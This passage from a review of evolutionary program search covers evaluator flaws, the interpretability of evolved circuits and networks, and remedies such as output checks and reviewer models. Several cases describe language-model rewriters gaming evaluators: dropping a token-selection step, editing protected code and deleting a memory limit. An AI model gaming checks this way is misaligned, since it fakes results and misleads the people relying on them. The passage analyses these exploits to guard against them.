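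In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a similar omission when they evolved policies for deciding which tokens to drop from a language model's cache. The cache stores data about each token the model reads, and with a long prompt it can take up more memory than the model itself. Two evolved policies that were supposed to drop 88% of the tokens scored 95.6 on a benchmark, almost the same as the 95.7 the model scored with its full cache, but both had kept every token. The language model that rewrote the policies had removed the step that selected the best tokens, and the evaluator never counted how many remained.

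With that step restored, the policies scored 68.2 and 27.0, below the 84.6 scored by the best genuine policy in the study. Poudel and colleagues investigated because 95.6 was suspiciously close to the score without compression. A score of 86 from the same flaw would have looked like a modest improvement.

### When the test is correct but too narrow

The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad included a problem about placing rectangular tiles on a 2025 × 2025 grid so that every row and column has exactly one uncovered square. The tiles may not overlap, and the aim is to use as few as possible. On an n × n grid, a simple construction takes 2n − 2 tiles, and the minimum is n + 2√n − 3, rounded up. For the Olympiad's grid, the simple construction takes 4,048 tiles and the minimum is 2,112.

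Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for a program that would work for every size n, but scored the programs only on perfect squares. Although the prompt influenced what the language model wrote, only these scores influenced which programs survived. AlphaEvolve found the minimum for all perfect squares. When the researchers ran one of its programs on other sizes, it was optimal for only some of them. Only 45 of the numbers up to 2,025 are perfect squares, so the tests covered at most about 2% of the requested sizes in that range.

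The best pattern for perfect squares differs slightly from the one that works for every n, so getting better at squares didn't necessarily bring the search closer to the general pattern. Whether the program counts as a failure depends on the task. It finds the best tiling for the original problem, since 2,025 is 45², but it doesn't prove that no better one exists. Physical tests can be too narrow in the same way. Thompson's circuit, for example, came to depend on the particular chip it evolved on.

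A candidate can also do well on the test by luck. Gideoni and colleagues compared three ways of searching for agent designs, programs that organise a series of calls to a language model. The agents answered questions from AIME, an American mathematics contest. Each search chose its design by accuracy on the 2024 questions, measured three times. On the 2025 questions, accuracy fell by more than 10% for all three.

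Harder questions in 2025 may explain part of the drop, but simple hand-made designs, which ask the model the same question five or ten times and take the most common answer, lost only about 5%. The researchers also tested the chosen designs ten times on the 2024 questions and found lower accuracy than was recorded during the searches.

Choosing the highest of many noisy scores is enough to cause such a drop. Suppose a search tests 50 designs that are all equally good and answer any question correctly 40% of the time. Each one answers 30 questions three times, which makes 90 answers. The standard deviation of its score is √(0.4 × 0.6/90), or about 5.2 percentage points. The best of 50 such scores is on average about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner appears to be about 52% accurate. On a new test it would average 40%. (Real questions differ in difficulty, which makes the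 noise somewhat smaller.)

### More varied cases and checks on the output

The usual protection against a narrow test is to vary the cases and keep some back to check the final candidates. Cheng and colleagues tested the value of variety by evolving rules for running jobs on cheap cloud computers, which the provider can withdraw at any time. Rules evolved on only one pattern of availability did worse on new patterns. Including a variety of patterns reduced this problem.

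Testing on new cases can't reveal a flaw that affects every case equally. Poudel and colleagues' search scored its policies on a small part of the benchmark, but the two policies that kept everything also scored 95.6 on the whole benchmark.

A check on the output would have caught these exploits at once. Poudel and colleagues now require each policy to return the permitted number of different tokens, and reject any other output as invalid instead of giving it a low score. Cheng and colleagues fixed their load balancer in a similar way, by requiring at least one copy of every expert. Such checks are easy to run and reliably stop the exploit they are written for. But researchers have to think of each requirement, and in both studies they did so only after an exploit showed that it was missing. Because the evidence consists of individual repairs, it doesn't show how many other exploits remain.

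### Smooth scores

A smooth score gives partial credit for getting closer to a solution, which mainly helps the search make progress. For a problem about arranging cylinders so that they touch one another, Georgiev and colleagues used a score based on distances, which worked better and faster than counting the touching cylinders. Cheng and colleagues similarly recommend giving invalid programs a reduced score instead of zero, because they may contain useful ideas.

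Penalising rule-breaking can create a new loophole if the penalty is too small. In the tiling problem, the evaluator gave an infinite penalty for overlapping tiles, but only a finite one for having the wrong number of uncovered squares in a row or column. The total to minimise was the number of tiles plus the number of missing or extra uncovered squares, counted once by row and once by column.

On a 36 × 36 grid, the best valid tiling uses 45 tiles. A single tile over the whole grid has 72 errors, because it leaves no uncovered square in any of the 36 rows or 36 columns. Its total is 1 + 72 = 73, so it loses to the best valid tiling. If each error counted half as much, its total would be 37 and it would beat every valid tiling. A smooth penalty therefore needs to be large enough that no invalid candidate can win, or the evaluator needs to check validity separately at the end.

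### Restricting what the model can edit

Cheng and colleagues report that exploits were more frequent and more subtle when the model could rewrite whole files than when it could only edit marked passages. In one case, a rewritten program deleted a memory limit it was supposed to stay within. They give examples but no rates, so the size of the effect is unknown. They recommend starting with restricted edits and allowing full rewrites only when the search needs more variety. The Darwin Gödel Machine similarly restricted its agents by keeping its benchmarks out of their reach.

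The software has to enforce the restriction on which code the model can change. In one of Poudel and colleagues' runs, comments in the starting program marked some of the code as off limits. But the evolutionary system, OpenEvolve, didn't mention this rule in its standard prompt or block edits that broke it. Over 1,500 iterations the model changed the protected code twice, and the second change again produced a policy that kept every token. By then the run had found a genuine policy within about half a point of the best one in the study, but the search discarded it.

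Restricting what the model can edit also can't prevent exploits in the part it can still change. A load balancer has to be able to decide how many copies of each expert to run, and that was enough to let one ignore nearly all the experts.

### Repeated evaluation

Repeating the test reduces the role of luck, but doing this for every candidate takes a lot of computation. Gideoni and colleagues recommend testing all candidates briefly and repeating the test only for the best ones. In the example with 50 designs, testing each one ten times would take 15,000 answers. Testing each one three times and then the top ten another ten times would take 4,500 + 3,000 = 7,500 answers, which agrees with their estimate that retesting only the top 20% halves the computation.

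They combined this with a rule that favours designs likely to beat all the others in a single run. Independent sampling then found a better design than any of the earlier searches. This is direct evidence that more careful selection helps, though it comes from only one task. But the new design did only about as well as asking the model ten times and taking the most common answer.

The final score also needs a fresh test, because choosing the best of the retested designs again favours those that scored well by luck. Repeating the test does not guard against an exploit that works every time. Feldt's simulator, for example, would have returned zero force however often he ran it with the same inputs.

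### A separate review of each candidate

A second language model can also read each program and reject those that exploit the evaluator. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, tested this on packing 26 circles into a unit square to maximise the sum of their radii. They used a stronger and a cheaper model to write the programs, but only the cheaper one to review them. Each run had the same total number of tokens. In some runs, the model writing the programs could also consult a record of earlier attempts.

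| Model writing the programs | Record of earlier attempts | Programs flagged by the reviewer | Best valid score with review | Best valid score without review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | yes | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| Stronger | no | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| Cheaper | yes | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |
| Cheaper | no | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |

Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models produce more exploits and therefore need more review. The difference in flagged programs is large, but it comes from two models, one task and two runs of each version. The reviewer may also have flagged some programs wrongly or missed other exploits.

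The paper credits review with improving the stronger model's results, but the table doesn't support this. The best valid score without review was at least as high in all four comparisons. Review uses tokens that could have been used to write more programs, which may explain why the cheaper model did worse with review.

The researchers also used a much simpler check, discarding any score above 3, and it did well here. Without review, the stronger model's runs returned scores above 10 billion. The limit is justified because the circles' areas can't add up to more than 1, so the squares of the 26 radii add up to at most 1/π, and the radii add up to at most √(26/π), or about 2.88. But an exploit that scored 2.7 would have passed this check and looked like a new record, while a reviewer who read the code might have caught it.

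### Formal proof

A formal proof can cover untested cases. AlphaEvolve's three-dimensional Kakeya sets had the expected size for the primes that Georgiev and colleagues tested. The computer-checked proof then established the formula for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Proof is the strongest of these remedies, but it isn't always available, as the four-dimensional case showed. The three-dimensional proof could be formalised because its steps were fairly elementary and the proof checker's library already contained what the proof needed.

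Sometimes a guaranteed bound can replace a full proof. Georgiev and colleagues also worked on a three-dimensional version of the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest object that can get round the corners of a corridor. They estimated the volume of AlphaEvolve's best shape at 1.84. They then guaranteed a volume of at least 1.81 with a more careful calculation, which allowed only small movements and kept only the parts that certainly stayed inside the corridor.

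A proof or a guaranteed bound can't correct a misspecified goal. Someone could have proved that the load balancer spread its work evenly even though it ignored 97% of the experts.

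## Why are evolved systems hard to understand, and how much can analysis recover?

When nobody can prove that a candidate works, the next best way to predict its behaviour outside its tests is to find out how it works. Engineers can usually explain their own designs because they chose each part for a reason. Nobody chooses the parts of an evolved design, so someone has to work out afterwards what they do. In the best-known attempt, researchers analysed a small circuit that Adrian Thompson had evolved on a real chip at the University of Sussex in the 1990s.

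### A circuit that tells two tones apart

Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that a computer can rewire by loading new bits into its memory. He used a 10 × 10 corner of the chip's 64 × 64 grid of cells. Each cell can take signals from its four neighbours, combine them with a logical function such as AND, and pass the result on. Eighteen bits set up each cell, so the genotype was 1,800 bits long.

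The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one and output a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would be easy with a clock to time the input, or with extra components that charge slowly, but Thompson allowed neither. Each cell responds within about 5 nanoseconds, and one cycle of the 1 kHz tone lasts 200,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible.

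The genetic algorithm was fairly conventional, with a population of 50, elitism, rank selection, a crossover rate of 0.7 and an average of 2.7 mutations per genotype. The evaluator loaded each candidate onto the chip, played it ten half-second tones in random order, five at each frequency, and calculated

F = (1/10) · |k₁ · Σ vₜ (1 kHz tones) − k₂ · Σ vₜ (10 kHz tones)|,

where vₜ is the output voltage added up over tone t. Thompson chose the constants k₁ and k₂ so that a circuit that merely copied its input to its output would score zero. With both constants set to 1, small measurement effects gave these useless circuits a slight advantage, and the search couldn't get past them.

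The best circuit in the random starting population produced 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 650 the output mostly stayed high for the 1 kHz tone, and from about generation 4,100 the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope. Thompson stopped at generation 5,000. The experiment took two to three weeks, including just over 14 days for 250,000 tests of five seconds each.

During the search, the output took shapes that would be meaningless in a digital circuit. A logic gate is an amplifier made of a few transistors. Its output settles at a clean 0 or 1 only if the designer follows certain rules, such as restricting when signals can feed back into the gates that produced them. Neither the fitness function nor the encoding enforced those rules, so the search could use the gates as analog components.

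### Thirty-two cells

Thompson first removed every cell with no connected path to the output, which left about half of them. He then wrote a program that repeatedly picked a cell at random, clamped its output to a constant 0 or 1, and kept the clamp if the circuit still scored as well. The program stopped when no more cells could be clamped without lowering the score.

The tests missed some small effects. Clamping any one of several cells in a corner of the grid made no measurable difference, but clamping them all did. In those cases Thompson watched the oscilloscope for several minutes after each change, looking for stray spikes.

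Of the 32 cells that mattered, several had no wired path to the output. Clamping most of these caused only stray pulses or a short delay, but clamping one severely damaged the circuit's performance, even though no other cell used its output. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling.

### What the 1999 analysis explained

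In 1999 Thompson and Paul Layzell, a colleague at Sussex, published a much fuller analysis. They found that the circuit responds to the length of a single pulse. A square wave is high for half of each cycle, so a pulse lasts 500 microseconds at 1 kHz and 50 microseconds at 10 kHz. Any change in the output occurs within 200 nanoseconds of the end of a pulse.

The circuit must therefore retain some trace of how long the pulse lasted. But when Thompson and Layzell looked for activity during the pulse, they found none:

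| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Drawing the cells as ordinary logic gates | While the input is high, nearly all the feedback loops are broken, and those parts settle within 20 nanoseconds. |
| Measuring power consumption | It returns to its resting level during a pulse. |
| Probing internal signals one at a time | No loop shows activity during a pulse, though some probes changed or stopped the circuit's behaviour. |
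| Adding a detector for extremely short pulses | It detected nothing. |
| Simulating the circuit | The simulation never told the tones apart, but it agreed that the circuit settles within tens of nanoseconds. |
| Rebuilding it from separate small chips | The copy didn't work and showed no activity during a pulse either. |

The loops break because one input of an AND or OR gate can fix the gate's output. For example, if one input of an AND gate is 0, its output is 0 whatever the other input does, so a signal going round the loop can't get through. The circuit is therefore static for more than 99.99% of a 500-microsecond pulse.

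Tracing the circuit's ancestors helped more. The earliest one that responded to frequency gave a steady low output during a pulse and then oscillated at one of two rates, depending on how long the pulse had been. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the slower rate. The two had identical logic diagrams and differed only in details that should not have mattered, such as where a cell took an input it didn't use.

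Thompson and Layzell found similar oscillations in part A of the final circuit. When a pulse ends, part A starts oscillating in a way that depends on the pulse's length. Two other parts, B and C, convert the first 100 nanoseconds of this oscillation into a steady output. The researchers understood this step well enough to simulate it.

This also largely explained the unconnected cells. All of them lay beside the wires from part A to the other two parts, or carried those wires. The circuit depends on precise delays along these wires, and changing the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as clamping the cells.

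Thompson and Layzell never found out how the length of a pulse affects part A's starting state when nothing seems to happen during the pulse. They ruled out several explanations, including circulating signals and heating. Their best guess was that some stray capacitance in the chip slowly charges or discharges during the pulse. The simulation and the rebuilt version both failed, which supports the idea that the effect comes from the chip itself.

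Thompson and Layzell could still assess whether the circuit would keep working over the long term, which matters to an engineer. Even a simple circuit with feedback can work normally for a long time and then suddenly behave differently, and half-second test tones would not reveal this. But each pulse returns the whole circuit to the same logical state, between 1,000 and 10,000 times a second, so a disturbance has little chance to build up. They concluded that such a long-term failure was highly unlikely, though their argument doesn't cover changes in the chip or its surroundings.

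### Other temperatures and other chips

During evolution the chip was at about 31°C, give or take 5°C, and the final circuit worked perfectly over that range. Thompson then tested it at 43°C and 23.5°C, and at each temperature one of the two tones produced an unsteady output. The circuit has no clock, so its timing depends on properties such as resistance and delay, which change with temperature.

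He also loaded the final population into a different region of the same chip. The previously fittest circuit lost about 7% of its score, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of perfect, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The original circuit also did worse on a second chip of the same model.

Other groups have seen the same dependence. *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999) reports that the frequencies of its evolved circuits were sensitive to temperature and to the individual chip. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, tested this on modern chips. An oscillator they built by hand ran at 9.37 to 9.91 MHz across four chips of the same model, a difference of about 6%. They then evolved an oscillator on one chip and moved it to three others. On two it produced no measurable output, and on the third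 it ran at a completely different frequency.

Variation between chips therefore affects human designs too, but the evolved circuit depended on it much more. But the comparison includes only one evolved circuit, whose frequency varied by as much as 100 Hz even on its original chip, so the experiment can't show how often evolved circuits fail to transfer.

As a remedy, Thompson proposed testing every candidate on several chips at different temperatures and supply voltages. He later did this with five chips, starting from the population that had produced the tone circuit, and robust behaviour evolved in four of five cases. Adrian Stoica's group tested some candidates in hardware and others in simulation, which favours circuits that work in both.

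These methods should also make analysis easier. If a circuit works in a simulator too, researchers can inspect every signal there without a probe that might disturb the circuit. But the search can no longer exploit the peculiarities of one chip, which may be how Thompson's circuit worked with so few cells.

Few people followed up this work. Whitley and colleagues attribute this to the manufacturer discontinuing Thompson's chip and makers of later chips keeping the meaning of their configuration bits secret. Others blamed slow testing and the difficulty of evolving larger circuits. Whitley and colleagues could resume the experiments only because hobbyists had worked out the configuration format of another chip.

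### No pressure to keep the parts separate

Thompson attributes the difference between evolved and conventional circuits to how people simplify design. They break a system into parts they can understand separately, restrict how the parts affect one another, and combine them into larger parts. In *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences*, Thompson, Harvey and Husbands (1996) point out that artificial evolution doesn't need these simplifications. A fitness function that measures only the final output doesn't reward them.

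*The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’* (Layzell, 1998) describes an evolved crossover filter from Koza's work. A crossover filter sends low notes to a loudspeaker's woofer and high notes to its tweeter. An engineer would normally design two independent filters, but the evolved circuit had many connections between its two halves, so neither half could be understood alone.

A tangled circuit can still be explained. Thompson also evolved an oscillator from 100 simulated gates, which ran at only 4 kHz even though each gate had a delay of about a nanosecond. Analysis showed that it combined two fast oscillations of nearly equal frequency. For example, signals at 10,000 kHz and 10,004 kHz drift in and out of step 4,000 times a second. The researchers could examine everything that affected this circuit because it was all in the simulator. For the tone circuit, they had the full configuration but not a full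 description of the chip.

An evolved circuit's behavior can even depend on physics outside the chip. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator in which the winning circuit acted as a radio instead of oscillating. It picked up the hum of a nearby computer and passed it to the measuring equipment. The source of the signal could not have been found from the circuit diagram alone.

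### Surplus code

Evolved programs are also hard to read because of bloat, the tendency of programs in genetic programming to keep growing after their scores have stopped improving. Much of the extra code has no effect, as in x + (y − y), which always equals x.

Surplus code can spread even though it doesn't improve the score of the program that contains it. Suppose a program has 10 instructions, all essential, and each mutation changes one at random. Every mutation then changes an essential instruction. If the program also has 90 useless instructions, only one mutation in ten changes an essential one, so its offspring are much more likely to inherit its score. Surplus code may also spread because far more long programs than short ones produce any given behaviour.

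Thompson suspected that a similar pressure had the opposite effect on his circuit. Its genotype had a fixed length, so evolution could reduce harmful mutations by making the circuit depend on fewer cells. This could explain why the working part was so small. In both cases, an analyst has to separate the working parts from the rest before explaining how the system works.

The usual precautions are to limit the size of programs or to subtract a small penalty for each instruction. With a penalty of 0.1, a 20-instruction program that scores 90 drops to 88, and a 50-instruction program that scores 91 drops to 86, so the shorter program ranks higher. If the penalty is too large, the search favours tiny programs that do very little.

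Researchers can also delete surplus code after the run. Simplifying x + (y − y) is easy, but it's often hard to tell whether a longer passage ever affects the result. They can remove the passage and see whether the score changes, much as Thompson did with his clamps. If the score stays the same, they know only that the passage doesn't matter for the inputs they tested.

### Charging for connections

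If evolved systems are tangled because nothing rewards separate parts, a different reward should help. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) tested this in *The evolutionary origins of modularity* by evolving neural networks to decide whether both halves of an eight-pixel image contain a target pattern, a problem Mouret and Clune later used to test MAP-Elites. Some searches rewarded performance alone. Others also rewarded keeping connections few and short, which doesn't directly reward separate parts. This second objective affected selection only a quarter of the time.

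The researchers measured modularity with a quantity called Q. In its simplest form, Q is the fraction of connections inside modules minus the fraction expected by chance, for the division into modules that makes this difference largest. For example, in a network of two triangles joined by a single connection, six of the seven connections are inside a triangle, or 0.857. The expected fraction is 0.5, so Q is 0.357.

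After 25,000 generations, the two methods compared as follows, with 50 runs of each:

| Measure | Performance alone | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity, Q (median) | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% of runs | 56% of runs |
| Separate nodes that each solve one half perfectly | 0% of runs | 39% of runs |
| Correct answers (median) | 98% | 100% |

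The modular networks were therefore at least as good at the task. They also adapted faster when Clune and colleagues changed the question to whether *either* half contained a pattern. Networks evolved with a connection cost typically needed 3 generations to solve the new problem, compared with 65 for the others.

A separate search found networks with perfect performance at both high and low modularity. Selection for performance alone therefore gives modular networks no advantage. Networks with a low penalty for their connections tend to be modular, so including that penalty in selection moves the population towards modularity.

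*The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015) found that connection costs also lead to modules nested within larger modules. Without a cost, the networks did not become hierarchical even on hierarchical tasks.

This is strong evidence that evolutionary search doesn't have to produce tangled structure. But the networks were very small, and in 44% of the runs with a connection cost, the inputs for the two halves did not end up in separate modules. Modularity also rose on a task with no separate parts, which was to detect whether any four pixels were on. A high modularity score (Q) therefore doesn't guarantee that each module has a function a person could name.

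### Formulas that people can read

Symbolic regression is genetic programming in which the candidates are formulas, scored by how well they fit data. In 2009 Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson used it to recover physical laws, including conservation laws, from recordings of swinging pendulums. An evolved formula is often easier to understand than a circuit or a neural network, because scientists already know how to read formulas.

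Size matters here too. Suppose an experimenter drops a ball and measures that it has fallen 5.0, 19.5 and 44.2 metres after 1, 2 and 3 seconds. In this invented example, a search returns three formulas of different lengths:

| Formula for distance | Numbers, variables and operations | Average error | Prediction for 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13t | 3 | 6.6 m | 130 m |
| 4.9t² | 5 | 0.1 m | 490 m |
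| 5.1t² − 0.8t + 0.7 | 11 | 0 m | 502.7 m |

The longest formula fits the measurements perfectly, but its extra terms only reproduce small measurement errors. The correct distance after 10 seconds is about 490 metres without air resistance. A search that reports the best formula at each length lets a person see that the fit improves greatly from 3 to 5 symbols but barely improves from 5 to 11.

A readable formula can still be a wrong explanation. With noisy data and many variables, several short formulas may fit about equally well but suggest different causes. People can at least see what each formula implies and design an experiment to distinguish between them.

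### Two networks that draw the same skull

Neural networks trained by gradient descent are also hard to understand, and evolved ones are not always worse. Kumar and colleagues trained a network by gradient descent to reproduce a skull image that visitors had bred on Picbreeder, and found that the evolved network was much cleaner.

The researchers first converted the evolved network into an equivalent one with regular layers. They then trained a second network with the same layers, starting from random weights, by gradient descent until its output matched the evolved network's. Each network calculates the colour of one pixel at a time, so the activity of any internal unit across all the pixels also forms a picture. These pictures show how the image builds up from layer to layer.

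In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists, and different units correspond to the overall shape, the eyes and the mouth. The whole network contains only 24 distinct patterns. The trained network has many more, including irregular ones that look nothing like a skull, and it doesn't produce left-right symmetry until the final layer.

Kumar and colleagues also varied one weight at a time. Changing one weight in the evolved network opened and closed the skull's mouth, and changing another made it wink, whereas changing any single weight in the trained network distorted the image without any recognisable meaning. Varying weights in random combinations gave similar results, so the difference between the networks doesn't seem to depend on varying the weights one by one.

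The researchers call the trained network's organisation "fractured" because the network handles the same feature in several separate places, and "entangled" because unrelated features affect one another. They compare it to badly organised software with the same code copied into many files.

This shows that an evolved network can be easier to understand than a trained one with the same output, but not that evolution generally has this effect. The comparison covers only a few small networks that each draw one picture, and Kumar and colleagues expect that evolutionary algorithms with a single fixed target would often produce fractured networks too. Picbreeder's networks also started small, grew gradually and were shaped by many people's choices, and any of these could have kept them orderly.

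Two later papers suggest that the structure doesn't require evolution. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent can also find networks that build Picbreeder images from reusable parts, but only within a narrow range of network depth and connectivity. Some of the disorder in the network trained to draw the skull may therefore come from the number and arrangement of its connections.

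In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) added a second network during training, an autoencoder that learns to compress and rebuild the first network's internal activity. The first network is trained both to do its task and to keep that activity easy to compress. When they trained a network to draw a Picbreeder butterfly this way, its internal patterns followed the butterfly's symmetry more closely than those of a network trained only to draw it.

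The researchers judged this improvement by eye, but they also measured how many training steps a small transformer (the kind of network used in language models) took to learn division modulo 97, counting until it reached 99% accuracy on problems it had not seen. With the added network, it typically needed about a twelfth as many steps as with a standard method alone. This suggests that regular internal structure can help a network generalise, but it doesn't measure how easily a person could understand the network. Stanley and Lehman worked on both this paper and the skull comparison, so the result revises their own earlier suggestion that an open-ended search might be necessary.

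### AlphaEvolve's two modes

Programs written by a language model are ordinary code, often with comments, so they are easier to read than a string of 1,800 bits. How much a reader can learn from them depends partly on what they were evolved to do. Georgiev and colleagues say that the programs from AlphaEvolve's search mode, which look for a single good object, are not easy to interpret. The last program in a series may only make small adjustments, so reading it doesn't reveal where the main idea came from.

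The object itself can still be informative. An object that AlphaEvolve found for the arithmetic Kakeya problem, a relative of the problem about lines in every direction, inspired a separate paper by Terence Tao. Dumas and colleagues found the 32 symmetries in AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying 4×4 matrices by studying its formulas, without needing to understand the program that had found them. Mathematical objects suit this kind of analysis because their description is complete, with no physical effects such as stray capacitance left out.

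In generalizer mode, each program has to build an object of any requested size, so people can study the rule as well as the object. AlphaEvolve's three-dimensional Kakeya set, for primes p that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, consists mainly of the points

(x, (a + b)/2 − x² − g, (a − b)/2),

where x is any number from 0 to p − 1, a and b are perfect squares, g is (p − 1)/4, and all the arithmetic is modulo p. Two simple families of points with x = 0 complete the set.

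Most of the set's size follows directly from this rule. There are p choices for x and (p + 1)/2 squares, counting zero, for each of a and b, which gives p(p + 1)²/4 points, or 45 of the set's 53 points when p = 5. A list of the 53 points would contain the same information for p = 5 but would not show how to build the set for p = 13.

Georgiev and colleagues also found that giving AlphaEvolve less information could produce better rules. When they wanted interpretable programs that worked for many sizes, they showed it the best known solutions only for small sizes. They think this encouraged more fundamental ideas. It may have worked because a program with few solutions to copy has to rely on a pattern, but they don't report a controlled comparison of the two modes or of different amounts of data.

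Even generalizer mode can produce constructions that are hard to understand. For Nikodym sets in three dimensions, AlphaEvolve's first promising construction used complicated surfaces defined by high-degree equations, and Deep Think, the system that had proved the Kakeya formula, had trouble analysing it. The researchers replaced the surfaces with simpler ones by hand and added a probabilistic argument. The resulting construction was better than both AlphaEvolve's and the previous best.
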